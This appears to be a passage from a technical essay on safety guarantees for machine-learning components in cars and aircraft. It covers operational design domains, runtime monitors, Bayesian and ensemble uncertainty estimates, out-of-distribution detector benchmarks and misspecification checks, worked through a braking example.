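Novelties cause the most trouble for a guarantee. Suppose the engineers measured all their stops on level roads and did not list slope as a parameter. At μ = 0.6 and 15 m/s, the car stops in about 19 m on a level road but needs about 23 m on a 10% descent. The difference exceeds the safety margin of 3.72 m, so the car is more likely than not to hit the obstacle. The monitor raises no alarm because the friction coefficient and speed are both well within range. In the arithmetic above, this trip belongs among those that leave the region where the world model is accurate, but the engineers have not counted it.

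Kaakai and colleagues use an aircraft's take-off to illustrate how a domain changes during development. The engineers specify an operational design domain for the learned component, with speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes at or above sea level, and other software in the component has to handle lower airfields. Later, they find that heavy cargo aircraft exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the developers don't exclude these aircraft, they have found a missing requirement, and the real domain extends to about Mach 0.5. A declared domain can match the training data and still be wrong about how people will use the aircraft.

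### A monitor tested in flight

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested a monitor for the operational design domain on a real aircraft. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the application, in which a learned component searches images from an onboard camera for people on the ground while an air taxi approaches its landing site. Missing a person could be fatal. The monitor consists of several smaller monitors, each supervising different parameters of the domain, and it also detects out-of-distribution inputs. Torens and colleagues conclude from the flight tests that such monitoring can support the performance and safety of the operation.

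Many of the operating domain's parameters are easy to check without a neural network. Torens and Gupta (2025) list altitude, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geofence (a permitted area on the map) as possible limits, and suggest that an operator could allow flights only between 10 am and 2 pm. A clock and a satellite receiver can check some of these limits far more reliably than a network could judge whether an image looks familiar. It is harder to tell whether an image taken at noon, at the right height and in clear weather still differs from the training images in some way that matters.

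The flight tests show that engineers can build such a monitor and fly with it. Estimating m, the monitor's miss rate, takes many more exits. A team that observed 59 independent exits without a miss could claim with 95% confidence that its monitor misses fewer than 5%. Showing with the same confidence that a fallback fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 independent handovers without a failure. Simulation can supply more cases, but the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces conditions outside the domain.

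### No finished standard for aircraft yet

Aviation has no published industry standard for certifying learned components. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the US-based SAE International is preparing one under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE (2026) describes it as the first international standard to set out industrial best practice in this area. A public consultation on the draft opened on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026, and gives a target of mid-2027 for its companion report on reinforcement learning.

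EASA's concept papers are also non-binding and set out what the agency expects to require later. The proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human may be remote or absent. Alongside it, EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Until these rules are final, developers and regulators have to settle much of what a "certified domain" means project by project.

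### Domains on the road

ISO 21448, a car industry standard since 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but low sun hides a pedestrian. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the function or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones through analysis and testing. The search continues after the cars go on sale, since real traffic keeps producing scenarios that nobody foresaw. The December 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers requirements for training data, the argument that the AI is safe enough, and checks during operation.

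A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a fallback can fail under unusual conditions. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city while Waymo's driverless taxis were in service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller and said it would adapt them.

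The cars could handle a single dark traffic signal, but the confirmation process did not work quickly during the citywide outage. The formula above treats f as a fixed share, which assumes that each vehicle leaves its domain independently. When one event affects a whole fleet, f depends on how many vehicles need help at once, so testing one car at a time will underestimate it.

### Where the exit probability comes from

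Most of the risk in the formula depends on P(leaving D), so engineers have to estimate it. They could use the world model to simulate a million trips and count how many leave D. If the model were exact inside D, the count would be right apart from sampling error, because everything that leads up to an exit happens inside D.

A learned world model is unlikely to be that accurate. Icy roads are almost absent from the car's neural prior, so the simulated cars almost never leave D. The engineers report a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, but the real risk without a monitor could be as high as 1 in 100. Their argument is circular because they use the model to estimate how often the car will meet conditions that the model barely represents.

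Small errors inside D can also add up. If the model's probability for any event at each time step differs from the true probability by at most δ, its exit probability over T steps can be wrong by as much as Tδ. At ten steps per second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps. To guarantee an error below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need a δ of about 3 in a billion, which no realistic amount of data could confirm. This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel. But a vehicle leaving the domain passes through its edge, where data are often thin and errors are likely to be largest. Drawing the boundary inside the data, at μ = 0.45 for the car, reduces this problem but makes exits more frequent.

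Safety engineers reply that they can estimate the exit probability without the world model, by counting exits in operation. Exits are usually much more common than accidents, so their rate is easier to measure. If 100 out of 10,000 independent trips leave D, the estimated exit rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. Human drivers can collect these data before the automated system takes control, using sensors that do not depend on the learned components to count the exits. For the car, a road thermometer and the wheel-slip signal from the brakes would detect most icy roads.

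I find this reply largely convincing for conditions that engineers have listed and can measure.

Counting the fleet's exits from the operating domain removes the circularity, because the estimate no longer depends on the model's predictions about unfamiliar roads. It works less well for conditions that nobody thought to list as parameters. If slope is not listed, for example, the count will not include steep descents, however many trips the fleet makes. Accident and near-miss reports can reveal such omissions, but only after vehicles have encountered the missing conditions.

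The measured exit rate also applies to a particular fleet, place and season. A rate from a dry city in summer is a poor guide to the rate in a mountain town in January. EASA wants developers to keep recording data after approval, partly to detect when inputs drift from the original ODD assumptions. A new controller can change the rate even on the same road network if it drives faster or chooses routes that the old one avoided. Its developers would have to measure the exit rate again before reusing the old bound.

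## Bayesian networks and deep ensembles, which report their own ignorance

Counting exits misses any condition the engineers did not list. Some researchers therefore want the learned component to output, with each prediction, a measure of how loosely its training data determine the answer. A verifier or runtime monitor could check this measure at any input, so nobody would have to declare a boundary in advance.

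The theoretical case for models that report their own uncertainty rests on Bayesian induction, which Dalrymple and colleagues propose for learned world models. They write that it solves the problem of confident error "on a theoretical level", but that doing it exactly usually takes too much computation. They argue that if a world model includes its own uncertainty, the verifier can account for it and give a weaker guarantee where the model is less reliable.

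### From one set of weights to many

Ordinary training looks for the single set of weights that fits the data best. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights. Engineers obtain and use this distribution in three steps.

1. They choose a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w before any data. The usual choice is a normal distribution centred on zero.
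2. They collect data D and apply Bayes' rule, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w). The result is the posterior, which favours weights that fit the data and were not too improbable to begin with.
3. To predict an outcome y at a new input x, they average the predictions of all these networks, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

On dry and wet roads, the measured stops force all the probable networks to predict nearly the same stopping distance. No measurement does this for ice, so the predictions can spread out. With K sampled networks that predict means m₁ to m_K and noise variances s₁² to s_K², the law of total variance becomes

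total variance = average of s_k² + average of (m_k − m̄)²,

where m̄ is the average of the means and the second term is again the epistemic part.

Suppose the engineers replace the braking network with five networks, all trained on the same stops, and treat them as equally likely. On ice, at μ = 0.1, the five predict 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56 m. Their mean is 50 m and their epistemic variance is 18 m², so their spread (standard deviation) is 4.2 m. On familiar roads, the spread is perhaps 0.2 m. Each network still predicts a scatter of 1 m everywhere, so nearly all the extra uncertainty on ice comes from disagreement between the networks.

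For classifiers, researchers usually replace variance with entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the classes. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the standard decomposition

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

The mutual information is the epistemic part. It measures how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the class. Suppose two networks classify a road as dry or wet. If both give each class 50%, the total entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero, so more training data would not help. If one gives "dry" 99% and the other gives it 1%, the average is again 50% and the total is again 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of it are mutual information. A single probability distribution therefore cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty,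 as Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019).

### How a safety query averages over the weights

In a probabilistic program, the weights are random values like any others. One line of the program draws w from the posterior, and another draws the friction coefficient. A third runs the network and draws a stopping distance, and a fourth checks whether this distance exceeds the gap at which the controller brakes. The verifier then needs no special rule for the network's uncertainty, since

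P(collision) = ∫ P(collision | w) p(w | D) dw

averages over the weights just as it would average over sensor noise.

If the controller brakes at the mean prediction plus 3.72 m, it starts braking at 53.72 m on ice. The probability of a collision is 1 in 10,000 or less under the networks that predict 44, 47 and 50 m, 24% under the one that predicts 53 m, and 99% under the one that predicts 56 m. The average is about 24%, so the verifier does not certify the controller at μ = 0.1, though it did when the probability was 1 in 10,000 under the single network. On a familiar road, the average is only 1.3 in 10,000, and the engineers can bring it back to 1 in 10,000 by making the controller brake about 7 cm earlier. The Bayesian approach is attractive because the guarantee fails where there are no data but barely changes elsewhere.

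This works only if the query fixes the friction coefficient. Otherwise the result is an average over friction coefficients, and the 24% would barely affect it if a neural prior gave ice almost no probability.

### Gaussian processes, where the kernel sets the uncertainty

A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions, without any weights. The modeller chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which is the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′. After observations with noise variance σ², the variance of the function at a new input x is

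k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ,

where kₓ holds the covariances between x and the training inputs, K holds those among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. With the common kernel s² exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), the entries of kₓ shrink towards zero as x moves away from the data, and the variance climbs back to its prior value s². This follows from the formula of the kernel, whatever the measured outcomes were.

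The modeller still has to choose the length scale ℓ. With ℓ = 0.1, the icy road has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the nearest training road, so the data hardly reduce the variance there. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.96, and little variance remains. Modellers often set ℓ to the value that makes the training data most probable, as Haußmann and colleagues describe, but the car's training data contain no ice, so that value may be wrong for icy roads.

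Even with a short length scale, a Gaussian process's uncertainty can be far too small. If the prior has a mean of 19 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, it predicts roughly 19 ± 10 m on ice, and the true value of 115 m is almost ten standard deviations away. The proven error bounds for Gaussian processes hold only under assumptions about the unknown function.

### Approximations and what each gives up

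A modern network can have millions of weights, and nobody can compute the integral over them exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest, by simulating a particle that slides over the posterior as if it were a landscape. In each round, the algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in small steps using the gradient over the whole data set, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. In the limit of long runs, the accepted points are true samples from the posterior.

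This accuracy takes an enormous amount of computing. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the method on image and text classifiers with 512 specialised chips in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, so they offer the results as a reference for methods that need less computing, not as a practical tool. The averaged predictions were better than those of ordinary training and of deep ensembles. With this careful approximation of the posterior, the networks were good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs but generalised surprisingly poorly when the inputs shifted.

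Variational inference uses ordinary optimisation to approximate the posterior over a network's weights. The modeller picks a simple family of distributions, often independent normals, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Haußmann and colleagues note that the true posterior lies outside the family in all relevant cases, so some error remains however long the search runs. Very different sets of weights can fit the same data, and a single normal distribution usually covers only one group of them.

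The Laplace approximation takes a trained network, measures how sharply the posterior falls off around its weights, and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature. Developers can add it without retraining, but it describes only the neighbourhood of one solution. Dropout also takes little extra work. It was originally a way to reduce overfitting by switching off random units during training. If developers leave it on afterwards, repeated runs on the same input give different answers, and the spread of these answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. However, all the answers come from thinned versions of one trained network, and the spread depends on how many units the developer chose to switch off.

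*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods that doesn't use a posterior. The developer trains several networks with the same architecture on the same data, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Each network outputs a full distribution and is trained with a proper scoring rule, which on average gives the true distribution the best score. The final prediction is the average over the networks. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, and the ensemble has no formal link to a prior.

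Deep ensembles may be closer to the Bayesian answer than some methods designed to approximate it. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than standard variational inference did.

Jain and Bates offer an explanation that does not use a posterior. They start from the bootstrap, which retrains the network many times, each time giving the training examples new random weights. The variation in the predictions shows how much they would change with different data. Jain and Bates prove that, under certain conditions, a bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty converges to the Bayesian mutual information as the amount of data grows. They then split this estimate into a part due to the choice of data and a part due to the random seed used in training.

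On four classification tasks with photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the part of the epistemic uncertainty due to the data was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times the part due to the seed. An ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the seed, gave values 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part. Ensembles therefore seem to capture most of the epistemic uncertainty that the bootstrap measures.

The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true process. Jain and Bates acknowledge that this is doubtful for deep networks. It's false for the braking networks, since no finite ReLU network matches the curve v²/(2μg) exactly.

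### Confidence far from the data

An ordinary ReLU classifier becomes almost certain far from its data, as Hein and colleagues proved. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a normal distribution over the weights changes this for classifiers with two classes. Using standard approximations, they write the averaged probability of the first class as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

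z = f(x) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x)).

Here f(x) is the score at the mean weights and v(x) is the variance of the score. Far from the data, f grows in proportion to distance and v grows with the square of the distance. The distance therefore cancels in z, which approaches a constant, and the confidence approaches a limit below 1. The same holds if only the last layer has a distribution over its weights, so the remedy needs little extra computation. With the Laplace approximation, it also leaves the network's choice of class unchanged.

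A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. Far from the training data, the limiting confidence is 83% if the score equals its standard deviation and 99.97% if it is five times its standard deviation. Developers can lower the limit by choosing a wider prior, though this also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. They added a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many units. The process has almost no variance near the data, so developers can add it to a trained Bayesian network with little effect on predictions there. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data, so z shrinks to zero and every class becomes equally probable.

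Both results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so neither covers the icy road.

### An alarm and a bound

A runtime monitor can raise alarms based on an uncertainty estimate if the estimate is clearly higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, whatever its size in metres. A verifier uses the estimate as a bound, so it must be at least as large as the actual error, except with the stated probability.

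The five braking networks work well as an alarm. Suppose they all predict about 29 m at μ = 0.4 and continue in straight lines below it, with slopes of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 m per unit of friction. These lines give the five predictions on ice and the following values for friction between μ = 0.4 and ice.

| Friction μ | True distance | Mean prediction | Error | Spread | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
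| 0.35 | 32.8 m | 32.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 0.4 |
| 0.30 | 38.2 m | 36.0 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 57.3 m | 43.0 m | 14.3 m | 2.8 m | 5.1 |
| 0.10 | 114.7 m | 50.0 m | 64.7 m | 4.2 m | 15 |

A monitor that raises an alarm when the spread exceeds 1 m would raise it at about μ = 0.33. At that friction, the mean prediction is only about 1 m too short, so most of the safety margin is left. The car can also compute the spread as soon as it has estimated the friction, before any obstacle is in sight, so the fallback has time to slow the car down.

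The alarm fails when the networks make the same mistake. On the 10% descent, their predictions agree to within 0.2 m because they receive μ = 0.6 but not the slope. If all five networks' predictions drifted towards the same constant far from the training data, they might also agree on ice.

The spread of the five networks' predictions works as an alarm, but it does not bound the error. The spread grows in proportion to how far the input is from the training data, while the error grows much faster, because all five networks extrapolate in straight lines and the true curve is not straight. On ice, the true distance exceeds the networks' mean prediction by 15 times the spread.

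The verifier's query has the same weakness. The verifier rejected braking at 53.72 m, but it would accept a controller that brakes at 59.3 m, because the average collision probability over the five networks at that distance is 1 in 10,000. On the real road, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s. If the engineers instead fit a normal distribution to the mean and total variance, the required distance rises to 66 m, which is still far too short.

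A statistician might object that five networks are too few to estimate a spread, and use Student's t-distribution, which allows for small samples. Leaving out the 1 m of scatter, this gives about 118 m, and the car would stop in time, but only by luck. With fifty networks of the same mean and spread, the same calculation gives about 67 m, which makes the car less safe even though the spread is estimated more precisely.

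More data from stops on dry and wet roads could have a similar effect. In a Bayesian model with a fixed number of weights, four times as much data typically halves the epistemic spread, including on ice if the model extrapolates in a straight line. The error on ice would still be about 65 m, which is about 30 times the new spread.

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) blame the use of a single probability distribution, which they argue cannot fully express ignorance. They add that a Bayesian posterior may look much the same whether the modeller has weak evidence or none at all. They propose that models output sets of distributions instead, and report that such models detected out-of-distribution images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did on a standard image data set. This result concerns detecting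 unfamiliar inputs and doesn't show that the sets would contain the true value. For the car, a set running from the lowest of the five predictions to the highest would cover 44 to 56 m but leave out the true distance. Any method that builds its set from these networks needs some further reason to include longer distances.

Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind a stronger Bayesian approach, with a distribution over whole theories of how the world works. Suppose the candidates include the formula v²/(2μg) as well as the five networks, and after the stops on dry and wet roads the formula has a posterior probability of 10%. A controller that brakes at 59.3 m then has a collision probability of about 10%, and the verifier rejects it. To lower that probability to 1 in 10,000, the controller has to brake at about 118 m, and the car stops. This works even though the networks hold the other 90%, because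 the bound only requires the true theory to have enough posterior probability. If the formula had a posterior probability of 1 in 20,000, it would hardly affect the result, and the verifier would accept braking at about 60 m.

To make such induction practical, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability, or updating a large collection of candidate programs as data arrive. They expect both methods to approach the true posterior with more computing. But more computing cannot add a theory that the prior left out. Engineers know the braking formula, so they can check that the prior includes it, but they have no such formula for a pedestrian's behaviour.

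## Separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs

The five braking networks could not detect the 10% descent, but the car's camera would have shown the road sloping down ahead. If the engineers had saved camera images from the training stops, a second program could have compared the new image with them and raised an alarm, even though the predictions looked normal. A separate detector can use information that the predictor never receives, and it won't necessarily make an error that all the networks share.

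Training such a detector can also take less data than extending the braking network. The engineers would have to measure stops on ice to extend the network to icy roads, but they need only photographs to train a detector to recognize dry and wet roads. They can add the detector to a finished component and test the detector separately. Many popular detectors are less independent than this because they use the outputs or internal activations of the network they are supposed to check.

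### How detectors score an input

Every detector computes a number for each input and compares it with a threshold. For classifiers, the simplest number is the highest class probability. It is used because networks tend to be less confident about images from classes they were never trained on, a finding described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022). But far from the training data, a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of its predictions.

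The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw class scores, which are the network's outputs before it turns them into probabilities. It usually has a minus sign in front. Suppose a road classifier gives "dry" and "wet" scores of 10 and 4 on a familiar road, and 2 and −4 on an unfamiliar one. The gap is 6 in both cases, so the classifier assigns "dry" a probability of 99.8% on both roads. The logarithm of the sum is about 10 on the first road and 2 on the second, so a detector can use the energy score to distinguish them. The energy score also fails if the highest class score grows as inputs move far from the training data.

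Other detectors measure distance in a network's feature space, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each input. For the Mahalanobis version, the developer records the average feature vector m_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ. The score of an input with features e is the smallest value over all classes of

(e − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − m_c).

A nearest-neighbour version instead uses the distance to the closest training examples. Both methods resemble the distance rules that chemists use, except that a network learns the descriptors. If the network has learned to ignore slope, it may give a steep road and a level one the same features.

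Some detectors use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns a probability density over inputs, and the detector flags inputs with low density. However, these models sometimes assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

Developers can also train the network on examples of outliers, a method called outlier exposure. They minimise

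average loss on familiar examples + λ × average of H(f(x), U) on outliers,

where H is the cross-entropy between the network's class probabilities f(x) and the uniform distribution U, and λ sets the weight of the second term. With two classes, H is 0.69 if the network answers 50:50 and 2.3 if it answers 99:1, so training pushes the network towards indecision on outliers. The engineers could use photographs of icy roads for this without ever braking on one.

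### How well they do on benchmarks

Researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95) describes a detector at a single threshold, and researchers define it in two ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 methods, counts unfamiliar inputs as the positives. Its threshold catches 95% of them, and the rate is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) counts familiar images as the positives. Its threshold accepts 95% of them, and the rate is the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted. This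 second version corresponds to m, the share of exits that a monitor misses.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor FPR@95, which is the share of familiar inputs it flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 95% has an FPR@95 of about 25%.

The table shows the AUROC that Zhang and colleagues measured for one method from each family, on a classifier trained on 200 classes of photographs from the ImageNet collection. "Near" images are harder to tell from the training classes than "far" ones. Zhang and colleagues left out generative models, which they judged generally less competitive and unproven on collections of this size.

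| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Energy | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance in feature space | 61.9% | 74.7% |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 81.6% | 93.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 84.8% | 89.0% |

No method was best in every test. Outlier exposure helped most when the test outliers resembled the training outliers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, it reached 88.3% on near images, compared with 80.3% for the highest class probability, but one of the test sets was similar to the outliers used in training. On the full ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, the best combination reached 82.2% on near images. If scores are again assumed to be normally distributed, that detector would have to flag about 63% of familiar images to catch 95% of the near ones.

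Zhang and colleagues also added familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred photographs and drawings, and counted them as familiar. The AUROC of most methods on near images then fell by more than 10 points, because they flagged a blurred dog as a new kind of object. A car's monitor with this fault might raise an alarm whenever the camera lens got dirty, even if the world model still predicted correctly.

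Newer networks have improved the results on older test sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA-02, a strong 2024 classifier. The best detector for each set wrongly accepted 1.2% of images in a set of plants, 16.9% in NINCO (a hand-checked set from 2023), and 48.2% in the hardest of the older sets. Mahalanobis distance, the weakest score in the table above, did well here with all feature vectors rescaled to the same length.

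Rozumnyi and colleagues' own test set was much harder. They started from 2,597 ImageNet-1k validation images that a recent relabelling effort had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators kept 655 that clearly showed something else, such as a freshwater fish that the original labellers had taken for an electric ray. The best detector on EVA-02 wrongly accepted 65.0% of them. People had already mislabelled these images, so the error rate is probably higher than a typical monitor would have. But the other figures are optimistic in one respect, because the researchers chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results, whereas an operator has to choose before knowing which unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

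Models that match images with text detected outliers better when they could compare each image with the names of possible outliers as well as with the 1,000 class names. With names suggested by a language model, the best model wrongly accepted 51.3% of the outlier images. With the correct names of the 522 outlier classes, it accepted only 6.0%. Its representation therefore contained enough information to separate most of the outliers, but separating them this well required the correct names.

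Most of these results concern everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds two newer benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444, and retunes existing detectors for each because the detectors' developers mostly tuned them on natural images. The retuning uses sample outliers where a benchmark provides them, but a car's engineers may not have any.

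If the monitor in the earlier arithmetic were replaced by one with m = 16.9%, with false alarms still at 5% and fallback failures at 1%, the upper limit would rise from about 12 to about 24 harmful trips per 10,000. With m = 65%, it would be about 71, not far below the 101 with no monitor. On a real trip, the monitor receives many images, which give it many chances to detect an exit, but if it misses the exit in one image, it will probably miss it in similar ones.

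### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it has good benchmark results. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, would be correct.

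Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of unfamiliar inputs than most real systems meet. OpenOOD's test of near images on ImageNet-1k has 45,000 familiar images and about 55,000 unfamiliar ones. On this test, about 96% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The AUROC does not reflect this difference from real use, because it does not depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers generally do not know this share. It also proves that detection is impossible to learn under some conditions.

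For half the alarms to be right, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs could wrongly flag only about 1 familiar input in 1,000. Engineers might achieve this by requiring three flagged camera images in a row before the detector raises an alarm. If errors on successive images were independent, a familiar scene would trigger an alarm about once in 8,000 attempts, and the detector would still catch 86% of unfamiliar scenes. About 87% of its alarms would be right. But successive images show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that causes one image to be wrongly flagged will probably do the same to the next two.

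Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate because they have plenty of familiar inputs. The miss rate is harder to measure. They can estimate it for ice if they have photographs of ice, but not for a condition they have never thought of.

### Detectors with a proof attached

A proof can replace part of this missing evidence. Diers and Pigorsch describe a variant of outlier exposure that comes close to providing one. For each outlier, training searches for a change of at most ε per pixel that makes the network as confident as possible, then teaches the network to stay undecided on the changed image. This makes the detector harder to fool, but the search may miss a change that makes the network more confident. A proof must establish an upper limit on the network's confidence over every permitted change.

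Interval arithmetic can provide this limit. The developer replaces each pixel value v with the interval from v − ε to v + ε, then computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. The final interval contains every output the network could produce for images whose pixels stay within those ranges. If the detector raises an alarm whenever confidence is below 70%, and the upper bound on confidence is 60%, then no change of up to ε per pixel can prevent the alarm.

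These intervals are often too wide to be useful. Suppose one unit subtracts a pixel's value from itself, and that value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of the value as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers. Developers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but this restricts what the network can compute, so it may detect fewer ordinary outliers than an uncertified detector. If the certified detector is a separate network, this restriction doesn't affect the main component's predictions.

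For some distance scores, it is easy to prove that an input that triggers the alarm will still trigger it after a small enough change. Suppose the score is the distance from the input to the nearest training example, and the alarm goes off at a score of 6 or more. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most r. If a photograph of ice scores 10, every image within a distance of 4 must also trigger the alarm. However, distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of what an image shows, since turning the camera slightly changes most of the pixels. Distance in feature space usually works better, but the proof then also needs a limit on how fast the features can change with the image.

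Both kinds of certificate apply only to neighbourhoods of particular images. A certificate for a hundred photographs of ice covers small changes to those photographs, such as sensor noise or deliberate tampering, but it doesn't cover a new photograph of ice outside those neighbourhoods, or one of a flooded road. The safety guarantee would require a proof that the alarm sounds wherever the world model is badly wrong, and the engineers cannot state that condition without knowing where the model is wrong.

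### Neural likelihoods and posteriors trained on simulations

In a probabilistic program, the inputs to a learned component may be whole sets of measurements. Scientists have the most experience with this case in simulation-based inference, where they have a simulator but no usable formula for the likelihood. They draw parameter values from a prior, simulate data for each, and train a network on the resulting pairs. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of network. Scientists can train either a neural likelihood, which a sampler combines with the prior to obtain the posterior, or a neural posterior, which learns the probability of the parameters given the data directly. The latter is amortised, meaning that after one long training run it returns an answer for any new data set almost at once.

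The training support is then the set of data that the simulator can produce. Real data can fall outside it if the simulator leaves something out, a mismatch called misspecification. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) explains that exact Bayesian inference then converges, under mild conditions, to the parameter value whose predictions are statistically closest to reality. This estimate is wrong but usually interpretable. A neural approximation also has to extrapolate, which *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and Warne, 2026) identifies as a cause of unreliable posteriors.

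Suppose the car estimates friction from how quickly it slows down, using a network trained on simulated level roads with μ between 0.05 and 1. On a 10% descent with μ = 0.08, the car speeds up by about 0.2 m/s every second with its brakes on. Apart from sensor noise, no simulated car sped up while braking. Exact inference would give an estimate close to 0.05, the lowest value available, which is wrong but cautious. Training doesn't constrain a neural posterior's output for such data, so it could assign high probability to a dry road. A neural likelihood has a similar weakness, because the data are extremely improbable for every value of μ and the estimate depends on ratios between tiny probabilities that the network never had to get right.

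*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) develops a check that can be run before anyone looks at the posterior.

1. A summary network reduces each data set to a few numbers, and an extra term in the training loss makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution.
2. The user passes the real data through the same network and compares their summaries w with the summaries z of fresh simulations, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), MMD² = E[κ(z, z′)] + E[κ(w, w′)] − 2E[κ(z, w)]. Here κ is a similarity score that is highest for identical summaries and falls towards zero with distance, and a prime marks a second independent draw.
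3. To set the threshold, the user computes the MMD for many batches of simulated data and picks the value that only a chosen share of them exceeds, such as 5%.

The user therefore knows the false-alarm rate in advance and needs no examples of misspecified data.

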